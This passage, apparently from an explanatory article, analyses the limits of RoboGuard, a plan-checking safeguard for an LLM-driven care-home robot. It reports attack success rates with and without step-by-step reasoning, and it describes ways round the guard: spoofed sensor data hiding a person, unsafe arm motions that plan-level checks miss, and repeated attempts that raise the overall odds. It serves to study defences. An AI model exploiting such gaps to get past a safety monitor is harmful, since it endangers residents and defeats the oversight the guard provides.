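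The remaining failures came from the first stage, for example when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. A cup of hot tea poses the same problem. Removing the step-by-step reasoning raised the attack's success rate in the simulated office building from 4.3% to 12.8%. That reasoning takes time, but RoboGuard queries the model only once per check, and a plan such as "take tea to room 12" can be delayed longer than a motor command.

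RoboGuard also depends on an accurate map. If false sensor data hide a person, the model lacks the information it needs to write a formula protecting her. RoboGuard checks plans, not arm movements, so it would approve a delivery even if the policy swung the cup across a resident's lap. The care-home robot would still need a motion filter and a stop button.

A low success rate per attack is less reassuring when the attacker can try again. At a 5.2% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 13 attempts if the attempts were independent. The home could block further instructions after several refusals, but an attacker could then lock out the carers by making bad requests. Blocking only the account that made the requests would reduce this problem, as long as the stop button still worked for everyone.
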